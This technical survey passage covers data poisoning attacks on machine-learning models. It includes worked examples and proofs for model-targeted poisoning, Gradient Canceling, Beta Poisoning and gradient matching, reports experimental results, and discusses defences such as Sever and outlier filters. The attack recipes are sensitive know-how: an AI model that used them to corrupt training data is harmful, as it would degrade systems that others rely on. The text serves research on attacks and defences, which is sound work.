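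In the regression example, the loss gap at the point $(1,y)$ is $\tfrac12w^2 - wy$. For positive $w$, the gap is larger at $y=-1$, so the attack adds $(1,-1)$ every time. After $k$ copies, training gives $w=(5-k)/(5+k)$. The parameter falls from 1 to 0.667, 0.429, 0.25, 0.111 and then 0, the target, after five points.

This method retrains the model in every round, which Lu and colleagues consider rather computationally demanding. Suya and colleagues found that adding two copies of each point cut the running time roughly in half on handwritten ones and sevens, and lowered the attack's success rate by at most 0.7%.

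### Why the gap shrinks

Suya and colleagues prove convergence by treating the attack as online learning. Retraining on everything seen so far is a standard online learning strategy called follow-the-leader. In each round, the learner uses the model with the lowest total loss to date.

The learner adds a penalty $C\,R(w)$ to the average training loss. Adding the penalty to each point's loss gives the same objective, so we define $f(w;z) = \ell(w;z) + C\,R(w)$. Let $F_t$ be the sum of $f$ over the $N$ clean points and the first $t$ poisoned ones. The model $w_t$ minimizes $F_{t-1}$, so $w_1$ is the clean model $w_c$.

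After the attacker adds $z_t$, retraining lowers the total loss by $\delta_t = F_t(w_t) - F_t(w_{t+1})$. Adding up the changes over $T$ rounds gives

$$F_0(w_c) + \sum_{t=1}^T f(w_t; z_t) = F_T(w_{T+1}) + \sum_{t=1}^T \delta_t.$$

The last model minimizes $F_T$, so $F_T(w_{T+1})$ is at most $F_T(w^\dagger)$. Substituting this and rearranging bounds the regret relative to the target:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big[f(w_t; z_t) - f(w^\dagger; z_t)\big] \;\le\; F_0(w^\dagger) - F_0(w_c) + \sum_{t=1}^T \delta_t.$$

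The first difference on the right is the target's extra loss on the clean data, which stays fixed however many points the attacker adds. The drops $\delta_t$ shrink because each new point has less effect on a model fitted to more points. If $f$ has curvature of at least $\mu$ and gradients no larger than $G$, then $\delta_t \le G^2/(2\mu(N+t))$, so their sum grows no faster than $\log T$.

Without a penalty, the left side is the sum of the $T$ largest loss gaps, one from each round. With a penalty, Suya and colleagues show that it is still at least a fixed fraction $\gamma>0$ of that sum, provided that some training set could produce the target. The smallest of the $T$ gaps can't exceed their average, so it is at most

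$$\frac{F_0(w^\dagger) - F_0(w_c) + \tfrac{G^2}{2\mu}(1+\log T)}{\gamma\,T} = O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right).$$

This rate requires bounded gradients and either a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty, as in a regularized SVM, or a strongly convex loss with a convex penalty. The guarantee is for the best round, which may not be the last, so the attacker should keep the poisoned set from the round with the smallest gap. The theorem in the main text omits the penalty from the target's extra clean loss, but the proof in the appendix includes it.

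In the regression example, the five gaps add up to 3.31. The target's extra clean loss accounts for 2.5 of this, and the drops from retraining account for the other 0.81. The inequality holds with equality here because the attack ends exactly at the target.

### How many points a target requires

Suya and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the number of poisoned points. If training produces $w^\dagger$, no other model $w$ can have a lower loss on the mixed data. Any advantage that $w$ has on the clean data must therefore be offset by the poison, and one point can offset at most the largest loss gap between $w$ and $w^\dagger$. Without regularization, this gives

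$$|D_p| \;\ge\; \frac{L(D_c, w^\dagger) - L(D_c, w)}{\max_z \big[\ell(w; z) - \ell(w^\dagger; z)\big]}.$$

With regularization, the numerator and denominator also include differences in the penalty. Every $w$ with a positive gap gives a valid bound, so the attacker can try many models and keep the highest value. The attack has already trained a model and found its largest gap in each round, which makes these bounds almost free. In the regression example they are:

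| Points added | $w$ | Largest loss gap | Lower bound from this $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.429 | 0.520 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.281 | 3.89 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 0.117 | 4.47 |

An attacker can add only whole points, so the lower bound of 4.47 means that reaching $w=0$ takes at least five. Even without rounding, the bound approaches five as $w$ approaches zero. The attack used five points, so it is optimal for this target.

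### Results on SVMs and logistic regression

Suya and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets, with no sanitization and a free choice of features and labels within the input space. On Adult, which contains census records, the attacker wanted the model to classify one cluster of low-income people as high-income. On the digits (MNIST 1–7) and on the photographs of dogs and fish used in earlier attacks, the attack was indiscriminate, and the targets were models with chosen error rates. The attack seldom reaches its target exactly, so Suya and colleagues calculated each lower bound for the model that the poison actually produced. These are the results for SVMs:

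| Data and target | Clean points | Poisoned points used | $\varepsilon$ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, first cluster | 15,682 | 1,866 | 12% | 1,667 |
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 13,007 | 1,737 | 13% | 874 |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 13,007 | 5,458 | 42% | 3,850 |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 13,007 | 6,192 | 48% | 4,904 |
| Dogs and fish, 30% error | 1,800 | 169 | 9% | 83 |

On Adult, any attack would need at least about 89% as many points to reach the same model. The gap between the number of points used and the lower bound is wider in the other rows, though it isn't clear whether better attacks exist or the bounds are loose. The bounds peaked partway through each run on these datasets, so running the attack for longer wouldn't have improved them.

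With equal numbers of points, the KKT attack did about as well as Suya and colleagues' attack in the indiscriminate SVM tests. Both brought accuracy on the digits down to 90.2% for the 10% target. But on the Adult cluster, accuracy fell to 0.5% with their attack and 15.4% with the KKT attack. Suya and colleagues suggest that the KKT attack often tries to match the target exactly with too few points, while theirs picks whichever point helps most at each stage.

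The difference was much larger for logistic regression:

| Data and target | Poisoned points | Accuracy after KKT attack | Accuracy after Suya and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 2,113 | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 3,907 | 97.1% | 87.1% |
| Dogs and fish, 30% error | 181 | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| Adult, second cluster (accuracy on the cluster) | 1,630 | 95.8% | 0.5% |

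On the dogs and fish data, the model trained with the KKT poison was slightly more accurate than the clean model, which scored 98.5%. Suya and colleagues attribute these failures to the nonconvex objective. Under logistic loss, their own attack also requires a nonconvex search for the point with the largest gap, but that search is easier. A weaker convergence guarantee still holds if the search always finds a point whose gap is at least a fixed fraction of the largest.

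The lower bound isn't guaranteed to hold when the search for the largest gap is approximate. The bound divides by that gap, so underestimating it would make the bound too high. Suya and colleagues therefore report no lower bounds for logistic regression.

### Budgets, targets and neural networks

An attack that converges as $T$ grows may still need too many points to be practical. For the digits, one target with about 10% error had a total clean loss of 4,941. A number of that size divided by $T$ falls to 0.1, the tolerance in these experiments, only after tens of thousands of points. The actual attack needed far fewer, but its 5,458 points were still 42% of the clean data, which is more than most attackers could add.

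The choice of target accounts for many of the poisoning points needed. Suya and colleagues improved the decoy procedure by selecting high-loss examples with an updated model instead of always using the clean one. For a target with about 15% error on the digits, this lowered the total clean loss from 5,428 to 4,642 and the number of points needed from 6,762 to 3,206. This may be because, in the proof, a target with less extra clean loss starts with a smaller numerator.

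The lower bound likewise applies to a specific model, not to a level of damage. Any poison that produced the model from the 10% target would need at least 3,850 points. But when Suya and colleagues aimed at an improved target with 15% error and stopped early, about 1,950 points ($\varepsilon=15\%$) brought accuracy down to 88.6%. This attack did more damage with about half as many points. A defender who took 3,850 as the minimum for a 10% error rate would therefore greatly overestimate the number of points an attacker needs.

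With the same target, the attack also did more damage than attacks that maximize loss directly. At $\varepsilon=30\%$, it lowered the SVM's accuracy to 84.3%, compared with 92.9% for the min-max attack and 97.2% for an influence attack, both run without their constraints for evading filters. Splitting the attack into two tasks makes the search for data easier, but the attacker still has to decide which bad model to target. Suya and colleagues chose their targets by trial and error and left a systematic method to future work.

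Target parameters can be useful even when nobody intends to steer training toward them. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) estimates how hard it is to attack a single test example, using parameters that misclassify it.

For neural networks, the convergence proof doesn't apply, and the loss gap can be misleading. Suya and colleagues attacked a small network trained on the digits 1 and 7, trying to make it misread the 1s. The gap shrank as intended, but accuracy on the 1s fell by less than 2%, even with more than half as many poisoned points as clean points. The attack worked after they restricted the poison to real images with wrong labels, trained on the whole dataset at each step, and gave the attacker the victim's starting weights. When the attacker didn't know the starting weights, the results varied widely, though the attack still did better than random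 label flipping. It remained unstable on convolutional networks.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, apply the two-task split to world models, which are networks that predict the results of an agent's actions so that the agent can plan. Their attacker looks for a target model that predicts fairly accurately but leads to bad plans, then alters the recorded outcomes in up to 10% of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples. The poison only has to give the original model a training gradient that points toward the target, rather than cancel a gradient at the target. This requirement suits a short fine-tuning run.

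For a simulated humanoid learning to walk, installing the target model directly cut the average score from 868 to 307, whereas poisoning with settings that favoured stealth cut it to 775. In tests with a range of targets and settings, poisoning reproduced much of the targets' effect on walking but fell well short on a pen-twirling task. Hu and colleagues attribute this shortfall to their choosing targets without regard to how easily altered data can produce them.

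## Which target models poisoned data can reach

In the 2023 paper that introduced Gradient Canceling, Lu and colleagues showed how to check, for common losses, whether a poisoning budget is too small to produce a target model. The check requires one pass over the clean data and no training.

Write $g$ for the average gradient of the clean examples at the target $w$, and $\bar g_p$ for the average gradient of the poisoned examples at the same parameters. The target is reachable at poisoning fraction $\varepsilon$ if some allowed poison satisfies

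$$g + \varepsilon\,\bar g_p = 0.$$

This is the optimality condition from the previous section, divided by the number of clean points. The definition allows fractional numbers of copies and does not consider how hard the poison is to find. An attacker can fill any unused budget with copies of the clean data, so a target reachable at one fraction is also reachable at every larger one.

### Regression has no threshold, but classification does

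In linear regression, a point's gradient is $x(w^\top x - y)$. If features and responses have no limits, the attacker can give it any direction and length, so a single point can cancel any clean gradient. In the one-parameter regression, five copies of $(1,-1)$ moved the trained parameter to 0, and one copy of $(1,-5)$ does the same. With a smaller budget, the attacker only needs more extreme values. When Lu and colleagues attacked a regression on synthetic data, they reached the target at every poisoning fraction they tried, and the poison lay farther from the clean data as the fraction shrank.

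Logistic regression is different. Let labels be 1 or −1 and multiply each example's features by its label to get signed features $\tilde x$, so that the model is right when $w^\top\tilde x$ is positive. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-w^\top\tilde x})$. With $t = w^\top\tilde x$, the inner product of the target with a poisoned point's gradient is

$$-\frac{t}{1+e^t} \;\ge\; -0.278.$$

The limit comes from the largest value of $t/(1+e^t)$, which occurs at $t\approx1.278$. Taking the inner product of the reachability condition with $w$ then gives

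$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{\langle w, g\rangle}{0.278}.$$

When $\langle w,g\rangle$ is positive, the clean data pull the parameters back toward zero, so the poison has to push them outward. Only points that the target classifies correctly push outward. Their push is weak both near the decision boundary and where the target is very confident, so each point's contribution is bounded. In regression, by contrast, a more extreme response always pushes harder.

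If features are unbounded, the condition is also sufficient, because the attacker can place all the poison along the direction of $g$ and then has only one number to match. If $\langle w,g\rangle$ is zero or negative, any positive fraction of poison is enough.

The ceiling depends on the loss, and for an SVM's hinge loss it is 1 instead of 0.278. Lu and colleagues construct a smooth loss that is zero on every correctly classified point, which makes the ceiling zero. No amount of added poison can then produce a model that misclassifies a clean point with a nonzero margin. This loss is not useful as a defence, because a model with all its parameters at zero also has zero loss on any dataset.

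### Small parameters and distant poison

Suppose every clean point has the signed feature 1 and the model has one parameter. Any negative $w$ misclassifies all of them. At $w=-1$ the clean gradient is −0.731, so $\langle w,g\rangle = 0.731$ and the attacker needs $\varepsilon\approx2.63$, or more than two poisoned points for each clean one. At $w=-0.1$ the clean gradient is −0.525 and the attacker needs only $\varepsilon\approx0.19$. The most effective poison still has $t\approx1.278$, so its signed feature must be near −12.8.

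The table adds a third target and shows how the minimum fraction changes when the attacker's features have limits:

| Target $w$ | Minimum $\varepsilon$, no limits | Poison's signed feature | Minimum $\varepsilon$, features within ±10 | Minimum $\varepsilon$, features within ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.63 | −1.28 | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| −0.1 | 0.19 | −12.8 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| −0.01 | 0.018 | −128 | 0.106 | 1.01 |

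All three targets have zero accuracy. If the poison's features are unbounded, the attacker can reach zero accuracy with arbitrarily little poison by choosing a negative target of small enough magnitude and making the features large enough. If the features must stay within ±1, as the clean features do, the poison must outnumber the clean data whichever negative target the attacker chooses. With features up to $B$, the attacker needs slightly more than $1/B$ times as much poison as clean data.

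Shrinking the target model's weight toward zero lowers its clean loss, which works against an attacker who wants a high loss. The model with $w=-1$ gives the wrong label a probability of 73% and has an average clean loss of 1.31, while the model with $w=-0.1$ gives it 52% and has a loss of 0.74.

Lu and colleagues tested the effect by halving the target parameters for three MNIST models. At $\varepsilon=3\%$, the accuracy drop rose from 22.97 to 44.11 percentage points for logistic regression, from 6.10 to 9.29 for a small network and from 9.55 to 12.03 for a convolutional network. A high threshold doesn't mean that a target is harmful. In one of their examples, the target is the clean model with its parameters doubled, which makes the same predictions as the clean model but takes $\varepsilon=0.67$ to produce.

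### Many classes and neural networks

With $c$ classes, the constant 0.278 becomes $\mathcal W((c-1)/e)$ by the same argument, where $\mathcal W$ is Lambert's function, the inverse of $xe^x$. For ten classes this is 1.10, so the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is about a quarter of what the two-class formula would give. Satisfying the bound is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because the bound follows from a single inner product, while the attacker must cancel every entry of the gradient.

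For a neural network, the bound applies to the last layer and treats the output of the earlier layers as features. It does not account for the gradients in those earlier layers, which the attacker must also cancel. Each poisoned example contributes a rank-one matrix to the last layer's gradient, so the attacker also needs at least as many distinct points as the rank of that layer's clean gradient, which can be as high as nine for ten classes.

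Lu and colleagues use the two-class constant for all the thresholds they report in their experiments, because they found that these thresholds better predicted whether an attack would succeed. The thresholds are rules of thumb, not proven minimums. For example, the TGDA attack had produced a ten-class logistic regression model using as many poisoned digits as clean ones, so that model should be reachable at $\varepsilon=1$ if training had finished. Its two-class threshold is 2.33, well above 1, while its ten-class bound is 0.59.

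Like the lower bound of Suya and colleagues, the threshold applies to one set of parameters, but computing it doesn't require searching for a point with the largest loss gap. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* bases one of its difficulty estimates on it. The method takes one gradient step from the clean model, just large enough to produce the wrong label, and computes the threshold for the resulting parameters. (The printed formula has $c-1/e$ in place of $(c-1)/e$, which rescales every threshold by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.) Other parameters might give the same wrong label with less poison, so the estimate is better suited to ranking examples than to guaranteeing that one is safe.

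### Gradient Canceling

Like the KKT attack, Gradient Canceling minimizes the squared length of the remaining gradient, $g + \varepsilon\,\bar g_p$. It starts from a random sample of clean training images, keeps their labels and changes their pixel values by gradient descent. It can project the images back into the feasible set after each step. The problem is convex over all distributions of poison, but not when the attacker optimizes the positions of a fixed number of points.

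The target models come from direct parameter corruption, in which an attacker with access to a trained model overwrites its parameters. Lu and colleagues use a 2020 method that moves the parameters along the gradient of the loss, up to a chosen distance from the clean model. Direct corruption does far more harm than poisoning for a similar change in the parameters. On MNIST, TGDA's poison moved a convolutional network's parameters by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points, while direct corruption moved them by 50% and lowered accuracy by 24.78 points.

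*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* chooses a target by preparing several at different distances from the clean model and discarding those whose threshold exceeds the budget. It then runs Gradient Canceling on the rest, drops those for which the objective stays high, and keeps the target that does the most damage on validation data. The main experiments use one target per model for every value of $\varepsilon$, so they don't apply the budget test at small fractions.

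The table gives the drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, after retraining from scratch. The minimum $\varepsilon$ is the proven bound, converted from the published two-class figures to the right number of classes.

| Data and model | Drop at the target | Minimum $\varepsilon$ for the target | Drop at $\varepsilon=3\%$ | Drop at $\varepsilon=100\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.87 | 0.29 | 22.97 | 67.01 |
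| MNIST, small network | 20.03 | 0.63 | 6.10 | 12.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.78 | 0.25 | 9.55 | 23.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 0.33 | 13.73 | 18.33 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 0.10 | 13.22 | 20.15 |

The 13.73-point drop for ResNet-18 is about two and a half times TGDA's at the same poisoning fraction, 3%. But that fraction is below the minimum in every row, so none of these attacks can have produced its target model.

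In the one-parameter example, an attack that misses its target model can still destroy accuracy. An attacker who aims for $w=-1$ puts the poison at −1.28, where it pushes hardest. With $\varepsilon=0.8$, less than a third of the threshold, training ends near $w=-0.02$, which misclassifies every clean point. With $\varepsilon=0.75$, it ends at a positive $w$, which classifies them all correctly. The threshold limits which parameters an attacker can produce, but it is a poor measure of how much accuracy an attacker can destroy.

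### Clipping and defences

The attacks in the table could use pixel values outside the range of real images. Lu and colleagues also clipped the MNIST poison to the range of the clean data, and tested both versions against Sever, which removed as many training points as the attacker had added. These are the accuracy drops at $\varepsilon=3\%$:

| Model | Unclipped | Clipped | Unclipped, after Sever | Clipped, after Sever |
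|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 | 11.28 | 12.81 | 9.66 |
| Small network | 6.10 | 3.25 | 3.22 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 | 5.87 | 5.55 | 4.36 |

(The paper gives the first figure as 22.97 elsewhere.) Clipping removed between 39% and 51% of the damage. Sever had much less effect on clipped poison than on unclipped poison, and for logistic regression it narrowed the gap between them from 11.5 points to about 3. Much of the extra damage from unclipped poison therefore depended on training without outlier detection.

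Sever also helped less as the budget grew. At $\varepsilon=10\%$ it reduced the damage to logistic regression only from 63.83 to 59.79 points. This fits the regression experiment, in which a larger budget allowed the poisoned data to be closer to the clean data.

Another defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so each poisoned point can influence only one model. With 3,000 parts and $\varepsilon=0.8\%$, it reduced the accuracy that the convolutional network lost to poisoning from 2.77 to 1.52 percentage points. But splitting the data also lowered the network's clean accuracy from 99.13% to 93.15%, so the undefended model was more accurate even when poisoned.

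### Two measurements of one attack

The result for ResNet-18 appears to conflict with a later test. Engstrom and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling on CIFAR-10 with 2.5% of the training data poisoned, and accuracy fell by less than one point. They attribute the difference to their requirement that poisoned examples be valid images, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

That explanation fits the one-parameter example, where limits on the features raised the minimum $\varepsilon$ from 0.018 to 1.01 for the smallest target. Clipping on MNIST also supports it, but removed only about half the damage. Engstrom and colleagues also attacked a smaller network with its own training recipe and let the attacker replace images instead of adding them. Replacement is unlikely to matter, because it strengthened Lu and colleagues' attack on MNIST only slightly, raising the drop for the convolutional network from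 9.55 to 9.62 points. No published comparison changes only the pixel limits while training all of ResNet-18, so the network and recipe may account for part of the gap.

The drop of 13.73 points thus measures the harm that unrestricted numerical inputs can do to a learner that doesn't check them. Gradient Canceling should be much less effective for an attacker who can submit only ordinary image files. Valid images can still do considerable harm, since metagradient descent lowered accuracy by 14 points within the same pixel limits, although it also optimized the labels.

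### Frozen feature extractors

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for the effect of pixel limits. The learner takes a network that someone else has trained without labels, freezes it, and trains only a linear layer on top, using labelled CIFAR-10 images. The inner problem is then logistic regression, as in Koh and Liang's attack on a frozen network, here with ten classes. Without poisoning, accuracy was 89.71% with a frozen ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and 93.03% with a frozen ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

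The table shows the accuracy drops at $\varepsilon=3\%$:

| What the attacker supplies | CIFAR-10 extractor | ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Target parameters, written directly | 36.71 | 43.50 |
| Poisoned features, bypassing the images | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Images without limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Images clipped and kept close to real ones | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Images from feature matching | 6.30 | 21.53 |

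An attacker who could insert features directly would almost reproduce the target model's accuracy. Poisoned images made without limits came fairly close, but their pixel values were about 100 times larger than those of clean images for the first extractor and 290 times larger for the second. When the limits were applied, most of the damage disappeared.

Feature matching first finds harmful features, then looks for images that produce similar features while staying close to real images. With the CIFAR-10 extractor, loosening the closeness requirement raised the drop from 6.30 to 14.37 points, but the noise became easy to see and pixel values reached 5.5 times the normal range. With the ImageNet extractor, even the stricter setting gave abnormally large values in 12% of the images. Removing those images cut the drop from 21.53 to 7.21 points.

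Lu (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, concludes that a large shift between the pre-training data and the final task's data can make a model significantly more vulnerable. The results above are consistent with this, but the two extractors also differ in architecture and number of features, so the shift may not be the only cause.

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes the underlying restriction as nested sets. Valid images can produce only some of the gradients that unrestricted inputs can, and those gradients are only some of all possible vectors. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the number of parameters in a typical network. Solving for the last layer's features, as in the second row of the table, skips the hardest restriction.

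### A zero gradient and the model training finds

For a neural network, training may never find a reachable target. The discussion of games used a model that predicts $w^2$, with a single clean example whose response is 1. The gradient of the loss is zero at $w=0$, so $w=0$ is reachable by definition, even without poison. But the curvature there is −2, so gradient descent moves away from $w=0$ unless it starts exactly there.

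Lu and colleagues note that the definition could include requirements on curvature or stability, but their thresholds don't include any and Gradient Canceling doesn't check for them. The reported accuracy drops aren't affected by this omission because they were measured on models trained on the poisoned data. However, the experiments use the same random seed for every attack, so they don't show how much the damage depends on where training starts.

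Poison can also ruin a model without steering it toward a target model. Bouaziz and colleagues let an attacker see the current parameters at every training step and design new poison for the next batch. The attacker picks a harmful gradient and searches for images whose gradients imitate it. Three of four runs with plain stochastic gradient descent diverged when poison made up 1% of each batch, even though every poisoned image was valid. The same attack on a learner using Adam mainly slowed training. Even with 10% poison, the best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 65.7%, though the network took ten epochs to reach it instead of four. Reachability can't distinguish these two learners because the condition for a zero gradient doesn't depend on the optimizer.

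## Attacks that avoid the bilevel problem

Most of the attacks so far use their computation to predict how the poison will change the trained model. An attacker can instead choose poison by a rule that tends to do harm, without calculating that change. Such rules can be thousands of times faster but may do less damage.

### Beta Poisoning

*The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rule of this kind, Beta Poisoning, for linear classifiers. The attacker picks a target class and adds points where that class is densest, but gives them another class's label. The two classes then overlap, so no straight boundary can separate them.

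Let $D_t$ be a sample of examples from the attacked class. The attacker estimates the density at a point $x_p$ by adding up bell-shaped curves of width $h$ centred on those examples, and looks for the point that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_p-x\|^2}{h}\right), \qquad x_p=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i x_i.$$

The second equation defines each poisoned point as a weighted sum of $k$ randomly chosen examples, so the attacker optimizes $k$ weights instead of every pixel. In the experiments, 15 weights were enough for MNIST images with 784 pixels, and 30 for CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values. After each step, the attack clips the point to the valid range. The attack doesn't train a model or use the victim's training data or parameters.

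The densest location usually isn't the most damaging one. Suppose a logistic regression has one parameter and no intercept, with positive examples at 1 and negative examples at −1. Beta Poisoning puts negative labels at 1, and training gives $w=\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This is positive whenever there are fewer poisoned points than clean ones, so every clean point stays correctly classified. Putting the negative labels at 10 instead would make $w$ negative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.1, and every clean point would be misclassified. But if features must lie between −1 and 1, the attacker can't do better than 1, Beta Poisoning's choice. Pixel limits may similarly explain part of the method's success on images.

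Cinà and colleagues tested it on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 400 and 300 training images. The bilevel baselines were the SVM attack of Biggio and colleagues and a later version for logistic regression. As the poison increased, accuracy fell steadily. Cinà and colleagues describe the damage from Beta Poisoning as comparable to that from the bilevel attacks, and sometimes greater when the victim was weakly regularized. The table gives the average time in seconds to produce poison making up 20% of the training set ($\varepsilon=25\%$):

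| Victim and data | Bilevel, strong regularization | Beta Poisoning | Bilevel, weak regularization | Beta Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits 4 and 0 | 123 | 11 | 149 | 11 |
| Logistic regression, digits 4 and 0 | 261 | 11 | 460 | 11 |
| SVM, frogs and ships | 116 | 7 | 40 | 7 |
| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 16,851 | 9 | 6,386 | 9 |

The gap in the last row, almost five hours against nine seconds, is good evidence against that particular bilevel solver. It is weaker evidence against bilevel optimization in general, since neither baseline used the faster approximations developed for neural networks. The poisoning budget was also large. In the spam experiments of Koh and colleagues, where poison was limited to $\varepsilon=3\%$ and had to pass a filter, optimized points did a great deal more harm than flipped labels, which did little. Beta Poisoning might do better than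 label flipping under those constraints, but the image experiments don't show that.

Cinà and colleagues left nonlinear models to future work. In *Beta poisoning attacks against machine learning models* (2022), Kara, Koprucu and Gursoy tested the attack on both linear and nonlinear models and confirmed that it works on linear ones.

### Detecting poison that is too typical

Poison placed at the densest point of a class will not look like an outlier, but it has a pattern of its own. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, observed that the poisoned points lie close together and near the mean of the attacked class, far from most other points with their label. They built four filters on these two observations:

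- The proximity filter removes points whose average distance to their nearest neighbours is unusually small.
- The neighbourhood filter removes a point if the majority label among its neighbours changes when the neighbourhood doubles in size.
- The mean-distance filter removes points that are labelled as the other class but lie within a set distance of the attacked class's mean.
- The clustering filter uses the same distances but finds the cutoff by grouping them.

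The first filter is almost the reverse of the nearest-neighbour rule that Koh and colleagues studied, because it targets the tight clusters that pass that rule. Beta Poisoning can't shift the mean that the last two filters rely on, because none of its points carry the attacked class's label.

With 20% poison, the proximity and mean-distance filters identified every poisoned point on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without removing any clean ones. The clustering filter did the same on MNIST and came close on CIFAR-10. The neighbourhood filter caught at least 98% of the poison, but 38% to 45% of the points it flagged were clean.

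The perfect scores depend on thresholds that Gulciftci and Gursoy tuned to maximize detection accuracy, which requires knowing which points are poisoned. A defender doesn't have this information. On both datasets, a threshold that was too low missed poisoned points, and one that was too high discarded clean data. The mean-distance and clustering filters also require knowing which class is under attack. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave attacks designed to evade the filters to future work. An obvious first test would be an attack that spreads the poisoned points out a little.

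### Gradient matching

The best-known shortcut for neural networks, gradient matching, uses gradients instead of densities. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Witches' Brew* for targeted attacks, which aim to make a network trained from scratch assign the attacker's label $y_t$ to one chosen image $x_t$. The attacker makes barely visible changes to a small share of the training images and leaves their labels correct.

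The easiest way to get this result would be to add the chosen image to the training set with the wrong label, which the rules of the attack forbid. The attacker instead alters permitted images so that their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient of that forbidden example. With $A(w)=\ell(w;x_t,y_t)$ as the attacker's loss, the attack minimizes

$$1-\frac{\big\langle \nabla A(w),\; \sum_{z\in D_p}\nabla_w\ell(w;z)\big\rangle}{\|\nabla A(w)\|\;\big\|\sum_{z\in D_p}\nabla_w\ell(w;z)\big\|}.$$

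The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the objective ignores their lengths. Geiping and colleagues chose the cosine because gradient lengths vary too much during training for any poison to match them all. The parameters $w$ come from a single clean model and stay fixed, so the attack requires no retraining and uses only the poisoned images, not the rest of the training set.

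Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison, which differentiates through short stretches of training on 24 networks, takes as much computation as nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training. Gradient matching takes about as much as one epoch, apart from training the clean model. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts on ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, a gradient matching attack took less than four GPU hours, while MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU days. Altering 0.05% of the ImageNet images was enough to succeed 80% of the time.

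Some of this success came from anticipating the victim's training routine. When the victim randomly cropped and flipped its images, a common practice, the success rate of the basic attack fell from 100% to 32.5%. Applying the same random changes while designing the poison raised the rate to 91%.

### Why alignment does not guarantee the outcome

Geiping and colleagues support the method with a proposition about gradient descent. Let $g$ be the victim's full training gradient, $c$ the cosine of its angle with $\nabla A$, and $M$ a bound on how fast $\nabla A$ can change. A training step of size $\eta$ then lowers the attacker's loss if

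$$\eta\,M\,\|g\| < 2c\,\|\nabla A\|.$$

(The printed condition swaps the two gradient lengths, which would permit larger steps as the training gradient grows.) They argue that if the alignment lasts, training will approach a point where the attacker's loss is flat.

The attack optimizes the angle at only one parameter vector, so it doesn't ensure that the alignment lasts. The proposition requires a favourable angle at nearly every step from an unknown starting point, which Geiping and colleagues call their strongest assumption. $g$ also includes the clean data, which the attack's objective leaves out. Finally, the attacker's loss need not be low at a stationary point.

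In the one-parameter regression, the clean data can keep a perfectly aligned poison from reaching its target. If the attacker wants the model to predict −1 at the input 1 and adds the poison $(1,-1)$, the poison's gradient and the attacker's gradient are both $w+1$, so they are perfectly aligned at every $w$ above −1. Training from the clean model still stops at $w=2/3$, where the clean data's gradient cancels the poison's, and the model predicts 2/3. The poison $(0.1,-0.1)$ is just as well aligned, since the cosine doesn't depend on gradient length, but its gradient is much shorter, so it moves $w$ only to 0.996.

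A large network can fit an unusual example without fitting the rest worse, so the clean data counteract the poison less. Geiping and colleagues measured the angle while a poisoned ResNet-18 trained and found that, on average, it stayed favourable to the attacker throughout. In a clean run it became unfavourable. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that setting, but Lu and colleagues point out that gradient matching is not guaranteed to reach given target parameters after retraining. Gradient Canceling explicitly aims to reach them.

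The results also vary greatly between targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* paired 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10 with all nine wrong labels and ran gradient matching eight times on each pair. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded every time on 59% of the 900 pairs and less than 40% of the time on 17% of them. Images that clean models classified correctly throughout training were the hardest to attack.

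These results do not measure indiscriminate damage. An attacker who targets one image has a single gradient to imitate, whereas lowering accuracy in general means working against the gradients of the clean data. A later indiscriminate version of gradient matching assumes that the attacker can modify the entire training set.

### Rebuilding the poison at every step

An attacker who could see the model throughout training wouldn't need to hope that the alignment lasts. Bouaziz and colleagues give the attacker this access in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, whose attack, described in the previous section, uses fresh poison for each batch. The method comes from privacy research, where an eavesdropper tries to reconstruct a training image from the gradient it produced. The eavesdropper knows that a matching image exists, but an attacker who wants to imitate a harmful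 gradient doesn't know whether any image can produce it.

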